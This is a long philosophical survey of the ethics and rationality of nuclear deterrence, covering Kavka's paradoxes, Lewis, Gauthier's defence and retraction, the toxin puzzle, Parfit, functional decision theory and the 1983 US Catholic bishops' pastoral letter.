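Some opponents of deterrence have argued that the intention to retaliate is wrong precisely because it corrupts those who hold it. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, finds this bizarre because it treats the people who run the policy as its victims. He thinks it hardly plausible to object to deterrence because it is bad for President Reagan or Mrs Thatcher, when its primary victims are the people who would die if it failed. McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but did not believe that the argument from wrongful intentions explained what was wrong with it. He seems right that the potential deaths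 matter more than the corruption. If an official's loss of virtue matters a great deal in N's case, it is mainly because it makes a massacre more likely.

### Benefactor and fiend

Lewis shared Kavka's view of the first paradox, but in *Devil's bargains and the real world* he worried that it was too easy. The view separates two acts, but the same person performs both.

Suppose American deterrence is just as Kavka describes. The officers in the missile fields and submarines are benefactors because they have formed the intention needed to protect their country. They are also "fiends in human shape" because they are now ready to kill on an unprecedented scale when there may be no country left to protect.

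Lewis did not despise them simply for being vengeful, because he doubted that anyone could love his country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies, and he thought it artificial to praise the love and condemn the disposition. But only a small share of nuclear vengeance would fall on the rulers who had ordered the attack and their loyal followers. Most would fall on people in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague who obeyed those rulers out of fear and whom Lewis regarded as fellow victims.

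Lewis accepted both judgments, that such an officer does right and that he would do wrong. He saw no need for a single verdict on the whole man unless there is a last judgment, and he was content to leave that verdict to the Judge. The case is easier to judge if the officer corrupts himself, because he is then good first and evil afterwards, though Lewis thought it more likely that people would merely neglect to improve themselves. This is a reasonable way to assess someone's character, but it gives less help to the officer, who must decide whether to become such a person.

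Lewis compared the case with a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in return for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero and a damned soul. He thought that a Christian should not try to settle which you would be, because the Devil cannot buy or sell salvation and the offer is bogus. He said the same about the paradox of nuclear deterrence.

### Whether any government has been in N's position

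Kavka expected few special deterrent situations in practice, because bluffing is generally a promising alternative. But he observed that writers on strategy often insisted on a real intention to retaliate, and that if they were right, the balance of terror might be one. Even if no such situation ever arose, he thought the paradoxes would show that some widely accepted moral principles are valid only on the assumption that none does. Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, accepted that deterrence can involve paradox but asked whether nuclear deterrence is really an example.

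Lewis argued that it is not, first by disputing the fourth condition. Because of the fallout, weather and missing information already described, a commander could never know that a counterattack would serve only vengeance. Lewis added that even with a perfect record of the explosions, the commander would not know how many more people would die from plague, anarchy or economic collapse. Surrender might be best. But a counterattack might limit or end the war, or deny the enemy control of the postwar world, and Lewis thought that launching one could well be right as a gamble on the available evidence. In the same way, if medicine is locked in a safe and nobody remembers the combination, it can be right to look for a safecracker, although dialling the correct numbers would be quicker.

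Missile crews would know even less than the commander. But they would know that their orders came from someone who shared their aims and was probably better informed, and that they could hope to act together only by obeying. So Lewis thought they would be right to fire if ordered to.

Lewis also disputed the first condition, that only an intention to do wrong will deter. He thought that officers who intended to strike back only where it was right would be frightening enough. Even the most precise attack on unfired missiles would destroy much besides the missiles, and an attacker would dread losing those missiles just after making an enemy of the United States. It also could not be sure that angry Americans would do only what they had intended. Lewis noted that a far smaller arsenal had been thought enough to deter Stalin.

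Lewis argued that if the officers do intend useless slaughter, it was wrong of them to form that intention, because deterrence did not need it and it puts the world in danger, and that they should be removed from their posts at once. There is still no paradox, since forming the intention and carrying it out would both be wrong.

The argument about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Kavka's fourth condition requires conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a person can have these without being certain. In the earlier example, retaliation was worth attempting only if it had more than a 60 percent chance of ending the war early. A commander who put the chance at 20 percent would not know that retaliation was useless, but he should still hold back. So Lewis's case depends mainly on the claim that a restrained intention deters well enough.

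Kavka and Kenny questioned this in their objection about all-out salvos. They allowed that limited retaliation might be right after a limited attack, but thought that the threat of a vengeful salvo against cities might be all that kept a limited nuclear war limited. Lewis denied that anyone could recognise an all-out attack. He also answered that fear of a counterattack meant to be useful would discourage an enemy from escalating. Plans for massive attacks could frighten the enemy even if no one intended to use them, because the enemy could not tell that from the plans.

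In 1987 Kavka considered two forms of deterrence that seem to avoid a wicked intention. Under "Scrupulous Retaliation", a country intends to strike only military and economic targets far from cities, a tighter limit than Lewis proposed. Under "No Intention", it keeps its weapons and plans but puts off deciding whether to use them. Kavka accepted that either policy would probably deter the cautious adversaries of his day. But he wanted a deterrent that would never fail, even against a reckless leader, and he noted that the Western democracies had taken a long time to understand Hitler. By the time a government recognised such an opponent and changed its policy, it might be too late.

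Kavka added that restraint might not be safer for enemy civilians if it made war more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack itself does 100 units of harm, and that scrupulous retaliation does 10 more instead of 60 but raises the chance of attack from 1 to 2 percent. The total expected loss rises from 1.6 to 2.2. But the expected harm to foreign civilians falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and it would not return to 0.6 until the chance of attack reached 6 percent. Kavka's point about civilians therefore holds only if restraint greatly weakens deterrence or the defender abandons its scruples during the war. He thought the second quite possible.

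An enemy could also move its most valuable assets into cities, leaving a defender unwilling to target cities with little to aim at. Kavka doubted that leaving the decision open kept a country free of a bad intention. He suggested that a group intends to do something if it has the means and the plans, and would probably do it when the time came. A country could meet this test even if its leaders were undecided. Every member might privately oppose retaliation but still do his part because he believed that the others expected it. If that is right, Lewis's advice not to infer intentions from plans applies more to presidents than to the organisations they command.

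Kavka concluded that nobody knows whether the first paradox applies to nuclear deterrence. That seems fair, since the answer depends on how much deterrence a country would lose by intending only what is right, and neither he nor Lewis could measure that. Lewis trusted the record of the Cold War, in which both sides had, as he put it, behaved like cowards, while Kavka worried about future leaders.

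### Keeping or changing the principle

By 1987 Kavka had restated the first paradox as three claims that cannot all be true: retaliation would be wrong; forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack; and it is wrong to form an intention to do what would be wrong. Kenny rejects the second claim. Gauthier, whose argument is about rationality, rejects the counterpart of the first, that retaliation would be irrational. In 1978 Kavka had seen no entirely satisfactory way out, but he now proposed to limit the third claim to exclude intentions that are bad to carry out but do enough good simply by existing. He thought people had formed the principle with ordinary plots and grudges in mind and had never considered a case like N's.

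Kavka rejected only the principle's claim that forming the intention must be wrong. He still held that the intention itself is morally bad and that anyone who has it is flawed in some way. This deals with the first paradox but leaves the other two, because a good agent still cannot form the intention without becoming worse.

In *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a more recent attempt, the Warsaw philosopher Martyna Pustoszkin keeps all of Kavka's conditions and the principle. She separates the intention to deter from the intention to retaliate, and extends the principle so that every intention has the moral status of the act it aims at. Since deterring an attack is good and retaliating is bad, the intention to deter is good and the intention to retaliate is bad. There is also a leader's intention to acquire the intention to retaliate, whose moral status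 she considers unclear until the leader acts.

She compares such a leader to someone who buys a theatre ticket and stays at home the next day. The change of plan does not make the purchase irrational. She acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the buyer wants to see the play when he buys the ticket, while the leader hopes from the start that the retaliation will never happen.

The distinction is useful for describing leaders who do not know what they would do, but it doesn't seem to dissolve Kavka's paradox. In a special deterrent situation, the intention to deter will probably fail unless the leader also has a real intention to retaliate, and Pustoszkin says that a leader who adopts that intention from the start is neither moral nor rational. N still needs the intention she condemns unless being undecided is enough to deter, in which case N was never in a special deterrent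 situation.

Pustoszkin also considers leaders who remain undecided but train their subordinates to be ready to fire. This case is closer to how a nuclear force works than that of a president who re-educates himself. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Farrell, she argues that such leaders do wrong by deliberately corrupting their subordinates, but less wrong than if they had resolved to retaliate themselves, because the subordinates cannot start a war on their own. That assumption does not hold for every force. Under the instructions that Johnson approved in 1964, senior commanders could have launched an all-out attack without him.

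## Gauthier's defence of carrying out a failed threat, and his retraction

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that a defender who has good reason to intend to retaliate also has good reason to retaliate once the threat has failed. Kavka and Lewis, by contrast, agreed that useless retaliation would be irrational, however much the defender had gained by intending it. Gauthier withdrew his argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), but he kept much of the theory of rationality behind it, and still thought that people often have reason to honour a commitment when they would be better off backing out.

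### The argument of 1984

Gauthier was writing about rationality in the sense of serving one's own aims, whatever they are. On the usual view, an act is rational if it maximises the agent's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Gauthier kept this test for forming an intention but dropped it for carrying one out. In outline, he argued:

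1. Forming the intention to retaliate maximises the defender's expected utility.
2. It is therefore rational to form it.
3. An act that carries out a rationally formed intention is itself rational, provided the agent allowed for the circumstances when forming it.
4. A defender who forms this intention has allowed for the chance that the attack will come anyway.
5. If the attack comes, it is therefore rational to retaliate.

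Whether the opening claim is true depends on the figures. Dworkin puts the condition in words: the original danger, the losses from an attack and the reduction in danger must all be large enough. In the two-move game, the defender loses 100 if it leaves an attack unanswered and 160 if it retaliates. Let *a* be the chance of an attack without the intention and *f* the chance with it. Forming the intention is the better choice when

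160*f* < 100*a*,

which means that *f* must be below 0.625*a*. In other words, the intention must remove more than 37.5 percent of the original danger. In the earlier example, it lowers the chance of attack from 10 percent to 1 percent and the expected loss from 10 to 1.6. If it lowered the chance only to 7 percent, the expected loss would rise to 11.2 and the defender should not form it.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the original danger because the game assumes that having the intention does no harm in itself. Dworkin would add the risk of accidental war and the threat's effects on both sides, and a small danger might then not justify the threat. He also doubted that anyone had reliable figures. A State Department official told him he had heard about calculated risk for years but had never seen a calculation.

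The argument depends most on its third step. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) follows the philosopher Mark Vorobej in calling this step the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the intention. Gauthier supported it partly by arguing that nobody can rationally intend an act they believe would be irrational. Since it is possible and rational to intend to retaliate, he reasoned, retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh objects that this seems to infer that a claim is true from the fact that its truth would be useful.

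He finds a more promising argument in Gauthier's comparison of two kinds of agent. An agent who chooses the best available act at every moment would not retaliate after an attack, so an opponent who understood this would have little to fear. An agent who chooses the most useful disposition and then acts on it can expect to do better, and Gauthier concluded that this way of choosing is the rational one. If her threat fails to deter an attack, her reason for retaliating is that the expected utility of her policy depended on her willingness "to stick to her guns".

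The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment ensured retaliation. If a machine fires the missiles, for example, nobody has a later choice to justify. But Gauthier made the stronger claim that a defender who is free to hold back, and who understands that retaliation will do only harm, is still rational in retaliating.

### Whether the act inherits anything

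Vorobej accepted for the sake of argument that a rational act is one that expresses the most useful disposition, but still concluded that retaliating is irrational. The disposition to retaliate is the most useful one before an attack. After an attack, the disposition to hold back is the most useful, because keeping the disposition to retaliate leads to a total loss of 160, while dropping it leads to a loss of 100. An agent who acts on the best disposition should therefore change dispositions after the attack. Gauthier's argument also relies on the premise that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. If retaliating will be irrational after an attack, this premise implies that the defender could not rationally have formed the intention to retaliate.

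Gauthier anticipated this objection and replied that the defender had already taken the possibility of failure into account when it adopted the policy, so recalculating after the attack would count the same loss twice. This is partly right, because the expected loss of 1.6 already includes a one percent chance of losing 160. But MacIntosh points out that when the defender adopted the policy, it could have led to either successful deterrence or retaliation, and successful deterrence is no longer possible. The figure of 1.6 was the right way to value the policy before the defender knew that deterrence had failed.

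Gauthier also accused Lewis of inconsistency, arguing that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must accept the actions it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis relied on his distinction between forming the intention and retaliating, and insisted on judging each on its own merits. He found it sad that forming the intention, the right act, might cause retaliation, the wrong one.

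Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, improves on this reply by questioning the word "requires". A deterrent policy requires the intention to retaliate, because that intention frightens the opponent, but not the retaliation itself, which will never happen if the policy succeeds. Even where someone with a useful disposition must expect to act on it, Parfit regards the harmful acts as unwelcome side effects. We can agree that we should arrange things so that these acts will occur, and still think the acts irrational.

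Some of the appeal of Gauthier's position came from the idea that a person should be consistent over time. If a defender formed the intention rationally and nothing about her has changed, it seems odd to call her irrational for following through. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues against him that a rational agent normally rejects vicious and useless acts, so her integrity is already in question when she forms the intention to commit one. I think this shows at least that consistency over time cannot settle the matter in Gauthier's favour.

 

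### An intention with no reason behind the act

Lewis took a different difficulty more seriously and discussed it in a footnote. An intention seems to combine beliefs and desires about your own future acts, so forming one takes more than saying "I shall". To implant an intention in yourself, you have to implant something that will move you to carry it out. That would be a desire, so acting on it would serve your desires. If it was rational to implant the intention, it would then seem rational to fulfil it.

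Lewis answered that retaliating would then be rational only in a minimal sense. It would satisfy the new desire but not the agent's desires as a whole, because the new desire would not fit with the rest. If a defender comes to crave revenge but still cares about the foreigners it would kill, retaliating satisfies the craving and goes against most of what the defender cares about.

Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty without involving war or wrongdoing. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you intend, at that moment, to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The scholar is very good at detecting what people intend, so you are unlikely to fool him. You keep any money he pays you whether or not you drink the toxin.

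You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But at eight o'clock the money will already be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form intentions just because having them would benefit them. A reason to intend an act usually comes from a reason to do it, and the scholar's offer gives you only a reason to intend. N's leader faces the same obstacle, with an enemy in place of the scholar.

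Gauthier thought that a rational person would drink the toxin, and he still thought so in 1994. He asked his critics to imagine a device that straps you to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin at eight. If this were the only way to convince the scholar, a night of discomfort and a day of illness would be worth enduring for a million dollars. It must then be even better to decide to drink the toxin and spend the night in your own bed.

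This shows that the ability to commit yourself is valuable, which Kavka could accept, but not that someone who wakes up free, with the money already in the bank, has a reason to drink. The straps work by taking that choice away. Gauthier's deeper complaint was that on Kavka's view a rational agent has to get around her own rationality to win the money, and he thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

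### Bombs, coconuts and a robber

Parfit mainly attacked the general inference that if a disposition is useful, acting on it is rational. He imagined that you and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. You try to enslave me by regularly threatening to explode a bomb that would kill us both. My only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, and I manage it. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us up unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, I should refuse to give you the coconut, even though I will die as a result.

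Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later proposed that a disposition must also have made one's life go better on the whole, judged by what one knows now. Parfit adapted the story to test this proposal. Suppose the disposition once saved my life, so that acquiring it was clearly worthwhile, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The revised rule still requires me to refuse, although I could hand over the coconut and soon be free. Loyalty to a promise may have some appeal, but Parfit saw little sense in dying out of loyalty to a disposition to ignore threats.

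A narrower rule would apply only while the disposition is still useful. This handles the coconut example, but Parfit had another, adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill my children unless I open my safe. I take a drag that makes me temporarily insane, so that threatening me becomes pointless. The robber sees me take it and knows what it does, so nothing I do afterwards affects him further. While he prepares to leave, I beat my children because I love them and burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. My insanity is useful throughout, so the narrower rule would count these acts as rational, which is hard to believe.

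Parfit also rejected the idea that a theory of rationality must be true if we would be better off believing it. Gauthier had conceded that a demon might reward people for false beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally, people would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Likewise, a nuclear power may be safer if its leaders believe that retaliation is rational, but that doesn't show that it is rational.

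### Changing what the defender wants

MacIntosh thought that Gauthier and his critics all made the mistake of assuming that the defender's preferences stay fixed. If a defender who wants as little harm as possible would prevent harm by wanting something else, its present preferences give it a reason to change them. It should come to prefer retaliation. Intending to retaliate and then retaliating would both be rational on the usual view, because both would serve the defender's new preferences.

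This goes further than the stray desire in Lewis's footnote, because the new preference has to outweigh the old concern for the dead. It also seems to avoid Vorobej's objection, because after the attack a defender who really prefers retaliation has no wish to minimise harm that would give it a reason to change back.

MacIntosh's later paper, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), extends the proposal to promises. He argues that people who would gain by being trusted should come to care more about keeping their word than about their original goals. He expects many philosophers to call this bad faith, and argues that forbidding it leads to contradictions. But in the nuclear case his proposal closely resembles the self-corruption that Kavka described. It may explain why the altered defender is rational given its new values. The original defender,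 who wanted to minimise harm, would still have every reason to regret what the altered defender did, and nobody has shown that leaders can change their values so thoroughly at will.

### Assurances and threats

Gauthier's own 1994 revision did not change the agent's aims. He began with a story, adapted from Hume, about two farmers. One has crops that will be ready next week, and her neighbour's will be ready in a fortnight. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. But she is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and she does not care about her neighbour, so once he has helped her, helping him in return will take effort and bring her no benefit. If at each moment she does whatever is best for her from then on, she will not help him, and a neighbour who knows this will not help her either.

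Gauthier thought something had gone wrong if the farmer's life went worse in this way because she acted on her reasons. She needs to give a sincere assurance, which she can do only if she expects to have a reason to keep it. He proposed that it is rational to honour a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Returning the help passes this test. She would do better still by taking the help and returning nothing, but she cannot plan to do that while giving a sincere assurance, which includes the intention to keep it.

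Threats usually fail the same test. Gauthier imagined two farms on a long lane, one farther from the road than the other. The farmer nearer the road needs her stretch of the lane whether or not her neighbour helps maintain it. When he proposes to stop helping, she threatens to let the lane decay if he does. If he stops anyway and she carries out her threat, she has no usable lane. Had she never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers to having no usable lane.

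Assurances differ from threats because a farmer has to honour an assurance only after it has worked and her neighbour has helped, but has to carry out a threat only after it has failed. A nuclear defender deciding whether to retaliate is also facing a failed threat. It would have lost at most 100 without the policy, and retaliation brings its loss to 160.

| Isolated commitment | Usual view | Gauthier in 1984 | Gauthier in 1994 |
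|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | Irrational | Rational | Rational |
| Drink the toxin | Irrational | Rational | Rational |
| Let the lane decay | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |
| Retaliate after a nuclear attack | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |

Gauthier saw that his new test also ruled out some useful assurances. Suppose that exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to you and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so you should want to offer it. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word will leave you with 0 when harvesting alone would have given you 5, so by the new test you should break your word.

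You might promise your neighbour that you will help only if you are lucky. He would then have an 80 percent chance of getting 10 and otherwise get nothing, for an expected value of 8. He would get 9 by working alone, so he would refuse. An unconditional assurance would have given him 10, and both of you would have expected to gain.

In 1984, Gauthier held that an agent should honour a commitment whenever it was a good bet at the time she made it, which is one way to recover these gains. He later rejected this view because a threat's failure shows the agent that she was mistaken to believe issuing it was her best course. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores what she has learned about how to achieve her aim.

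This argument seems incomplete as it stands. A reasonable bet can still lose, and insuring a house is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. The defender has learned that the good result is no longer available. That is a reason against giving up anything more for it, but it is Vorobej's reason, and it applies equally to the farmer whose neighbour has already finished helping her.

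### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier allowed that carrying out a failed threat can be rational. Suppose a firm has a policy of cutting its prices whenever a competitor does. One round of retaliation may cost more than it brings in, even allowing for the firm's reputation. But the firm should compare its position with what it could have expected without the policy. Suppose the policy has earned it 5 units a year for ten years. If a price war costs 20, the firm is still 30 ahead and can rationally retaliate, but if it costs 80, the firm would have done better without the policy.

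An apocalyptic threat is one that would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. The harm would exceed everything that the policy had gained or could be expected to gain, so carrying out the threat would be irrational even as part of a policy. Since a rational agent cannot intend to do what it believes it will have no reason to do, Gauthier concluded that such an agent "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat". He acknowledged that rational deterrence was more limited than he had previously recognised.

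Whether this ban covers nuclear retaliation depends on which gains and losses are counted. It covers retaliation in the two-move game, where there are no earlier gains to count. But suppose that deterrence had kept the peace for forty years, that an attack would otherwise have come at the start, and that each year of peace was worth 5. The policy would have gained 200 before it failed. Even after losing 160, the defender would be better off than if it had never had the policy, so Gauthier's test would allow it to retaliate. Parfit's coconut example seems as damaging here as it was to the earlier theory, because forty years of peace are no reason to kill millions of people when the peace ends.

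Gauthier also admitted that an agent might be in a position where only a sincere apocalyptic threat could save it, and that its rationality would prevent it from making one. He no longer believed that any theory could ensure that acting on one's reasons looks best both before and after the result is known. MacIntosh finds it strange that people's aversion to massive harm is what prevents them from deterring it.

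Kroon rejects the premise that produces this outcome, arguing that a fully rational agent can form and keep the deterrent intention while knowing that retaliation would be irrational. If he is right, the agent needs neither Gauthier's original defence of retaliation nor Kavka's programme of self-corruption. Such an account has to address the toxin puzzle, since most people find it hard to see how they could intend to drink the toxin while knowing that they would have no reason to drink it.

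### Choosing a policy before knowing the result

The view that Gauthier gave up has returned in two newer decision theories, whose creators were mostly interested in how to design artificial agents. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent chooses a policy that specifies what it will do in every situation it might meet. It picks the policy that had the highest expected value before it learned which situation it was in, and then does what that policy prescribes.

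Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the fact that other people may predict a decision by working through the same reasoning that produces it. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure and ask which output would have the best results, including the effects of others accurately predicting it. On this view, a defender that decides not to retaliate after an attack also determines what a good enough predictor would have expected beforehand.

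In the earlier example, a policy of holding back has an expected loss of 10, and a policy of retaliating, which leaves a 1 percent chance of attack, has an expected loss of 1.6. If the attack comes, an ordinary agent compares a loss of 100 from holding back with a loss of 160 from retaliating, and holds back. An updateless agent still compares 10 with 1.6, so it retaliates. A functional agent also retaliates if the attacker's forecast depended on the defender's decision procedure.

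These theories do not need the Inheritance Principle. The agent makes a single choice of policy or procedure, so there is no separate act of forming an intention from which the retaliation could inherit its rationality. The theories also avoid Gauthier's argument from new knowledge, because the agent deliberately does not let the result change how it values the policy. For the same reason, the agent can give the risky assurance worth 6.4 and honour it when its luck is bad.

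However, the defender would include retaliation in its policy only where the prospect of it makes an attack less likely. Suppose half of the remaining attacks are accidents that the defender can recognise, and its policy does not affect how often they happen. If it retaliates only against deliberate attacks, its expected loss is 0.005 × 160 + 0.005 × 100 = 1.3, compared with 1.6 for retaliating every time.

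If an attacker could predict the defender's response perfectly, the threat would never fail, because an attacker who foresaw certain retaliation would not attack. The defender could adopt a policy of retaliating without ever having to carry it out. If the predictor is imperfect, attacks sometimes occur, and people die in the retaliation. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this problem with an example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left one, she would have left out the bomb.

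According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box, since people who would do so almost always save $100. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong when you can see the bomb. A defender of the theory can reply that anyone choosing a policy before the prediction would choose to take the left box. That is true, but Gauthier gave the same reply about the coconut, and it will persuade only someone who already thinks the earlier point of view should govern the later choice.

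In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection about a man who is already being blackmailed. Paying would cost him little and refusing would ruin him, yet functional decision theory may tell him to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Gauthier had raised a related problem in 1994 by suggesting that rational people might adopt a policy of resisting threats. If a defender can adopt a policy of retaliating and an attacker can adopt a policy of ignoring retaliation, choosing policies instead of single acts does not settle which of them should give way.

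It is also unclear what counts as a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares did not have a complete account of when one process depends on the output of another, and nuclear adversaries are far from their clearest cases. A government planning an attack would probably judge the risk of retaliation from the other side's weapons, war plans and past behaviour. It would have no detailed model of how a particular president would reason an hour after losing several cities. If its forecast would have been the same whatever that president decided, functional decision theory agrees with the ordinary view that he should not retaliate.

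## The American Catholic bishops' letter of 1983

Theories of rational choice concern whether retaliation would serve the defender's aims. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States answered the moral questions of whether retaliation would be murder and whether a country that thinks so may go on threatening it. The work is a pastoral letter, a formal teaching document addressed mainly to Catholics. The bishops adopted it on 3 May by 238 votes to 9, according to the official summary (United States Catholic Conference, 1983).

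The bishops did not claim the same authority for everything in the letter. Some passages restate principles that they considered binding on everyone, such as the immunity of noncombatants, which forbids deliberately killing civilians. Others apply those principles to policies on which, they said, people of good will could disagree. One such application is the judgement that the American deterrent could stay for the time being.

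### What the letter forbids and what it accepts

The bishops wrote that nuclear weapons may "under no circumstances" be used to destroy population centres or other mainly civilian targets. They explicitly included retaliation, condemning attacks on enemy cities even "after our own have already been struck". They added that no Christian may carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing noncombatants, which covers missile crews as well as presidents. Under the letter, a Catholic officer ordered to strike cities after deterrence had failed would therefore have to refuse.

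The bishops also opposed starting a nuclear war on any scale. They did not quite rule out a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack, but they doubted that it would stay limited. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether commanders could keep to selected targets amid the destruction, and whether millions would still die. They said the burden of proof lay with those who thought a nuclear war could be kept limited.

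The bishops also wrote that a government may not intend to kill innocent people, even to prevent a nuclear war. This is Kavka's Wrongful Intentions Principle applied to nuclear weapons. The bishops held to it even if following it meant that they and people they loved would die.

The bishops nevertheless gave deterrence what they called a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. They were following Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament. They said deterrence must serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out plans for prevailing in a long nuclear war. The United States should have enough weapons to deter and not seek superiority, and it should judge each new weapon or doctrine by whether it made disarmament more likely.

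It is hard to see how American forces were supposed to respond to an attack under these principles. A deterrent threat needs some response that the threatener is prepared to carry out, and the letter does not identify one that the bishops would approve. Their demands are also in tension. Sparing cities pushes planners towards counterforce targeting, but the bishops warned that a purely counterforce strategy could threaten the other side's retaliatory weapons and make war more likely in a crisis.

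*Pastoral Inconsistent?*, an article in *Theological Studies*, quotes Eric Mack's complaint that the bishops had adopted a principle condemning every feasible forcible defence, and then pretended it did not exist. The bishops can be read more charitably. They explained that a total condemnation would depend on "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events", which they were not ready to make. They could accept that the weapons existed for now without approving any particular use of them. This is a coherent view about owning nuclear weapons, but it doesn't settle what the people in charge of them should intend in the meantime.

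### Civilian deaths that nobody intends

The bishops tried to find out what American officials intended. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to them in January 1983 that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such" and that it threatened the Soviet armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war. He would not promise that cities would be safe, because the Soviets might then move their forces into them.

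This answer fits the principle of double effect, an old doctrine in Catholic ethics which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The act must not be wrong in itself, the harm must be neither the goal nor the means to it, and the good must be in proportion to the harm. On this view, a pilot may bomb a munitions factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, but he may not bomb those people to demoralise the workers, even if the same number would die.

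One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine that the civilians are away. A warhead aimed at a command post in Moscow would still destroy it, but a strike meant to kill a quarter of the Soviet population would fail. McMahan points out, however, that there is no agreed test of what counts as intended. He cites *The Church and the Bomb*, a British study which argued that anyone who chooses to fight with nuclear weapons among civilians is aiming at their deaths.

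The bishops accepted that Clark's assurance answered the worry about intention, at least in principle, but not that it made the policy moral. Their advisers told them that the American war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow alone and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials conceded that, in a substantial exchange, deaths from attacks on military targets would be "almost indistinguishable" from deaths in a deliberate attack on cities. The Pentagon's 1962 projections had shown a larger difference, but even the 21 million Soviet deaths they gave for attacks on purely military targets are very hard to call proportionate. The bishops thought it perverse to excuse a weapon that "unintentionally" killed even a million innocent people because they lived near a military target.

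Proportion also depends on what the strike could still achieve. Before a war, a strategist might weigh the civilian deaths against the conquest that the threat is supposed to prevent. Once the threat has failed, the deaths can be weighed only against the good that retaliation itself would do, such as destroying missiles that the enemy has not yet fired. If it would do no good, even one unintended death would be disproportionate.

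Kenny thought the best ethical defence of the deterrent was the idea of a limited strike on military forces, transport and command, but he thought this defence failed. He expected such a strike to kill tens of millions of people in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. In a British government exercise that assumed no bombs on inner London, the simulated death toll in the London area reached about five million within two months. A just war also needs some hope of success, and an enemy with missiles left could reply by destroying cities. Defenders of the limited strike answer that the enemy would hold back. Kenny objected that it would do so only for fear of an all-out attack on its own people, the threat these defenders claim not to be making.

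### A will that is already murderous

If no use of nuclear weapons frightening enough to deter is permissible, a country could still keep the weapons and resolve never to fire them. Kenny thought this was roughly the position of the American bishops and of Cardinal Basil Hume in Britain. He agreed that it was consistent in one respect, since retaliation cannot make a deterrent work after it has failed. But a country that announced the resolution might no longer deter anyone. Hume wrote in *The Times* in November 1983 that, if deterrence failed, those concerned would bear "a heavy responsibility", but he did not say how they should discharge it. Kenny thought this was the question that mattered. He could discuss risks calmly with someone who would surrender at that point, but he called someone who would fire "a man with murder in his heart".

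The philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, all Catholics, developed the strict argument at book length in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). In outline it runs:

1. It is never permissible to kill innocent people intentionally.
2. Someone who intends to kill them if a certain event occurs already has a murderous will.
3. Nuclear deterrence needs people who have that intention.
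4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore impermissible, whatever would follow from giving it up.

"Innocent" here means not taking part in the fighting or in other violent wrongdoing, whatever else a person may have done. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, Grisez (1982) supported the claim about the will with the example of a terrorist who will set off a bomb if a government refuses his demands. Grisez held that the terrorist is already morally a murderer, even though he hopes that nobody will die. The condition affects whether he acts on his willingness to kill, but it doesn't change that willingness.

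Kenny made the same point by asking when a condition makes an intention acceptable. It is acceptable to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because it is acceptable to imprison convicted people. If destroying a city is wrong whatever the enemy has done, adding "if they attack us" does not make the intention to destroy it acceptable.

One reply, which *The Times* attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes, was that the intention to retaliate might be innocent if having it ensured that no attack came. Bishop Christopher Butler answered that nobody can intend to respond to something he is certain will never happen. Kenny thought this decisive, but it applies only if the person is certain there will be no attack. Kavka's argument requires only that the intention make an attack very unlikely, and people often form plans for unlikely events.

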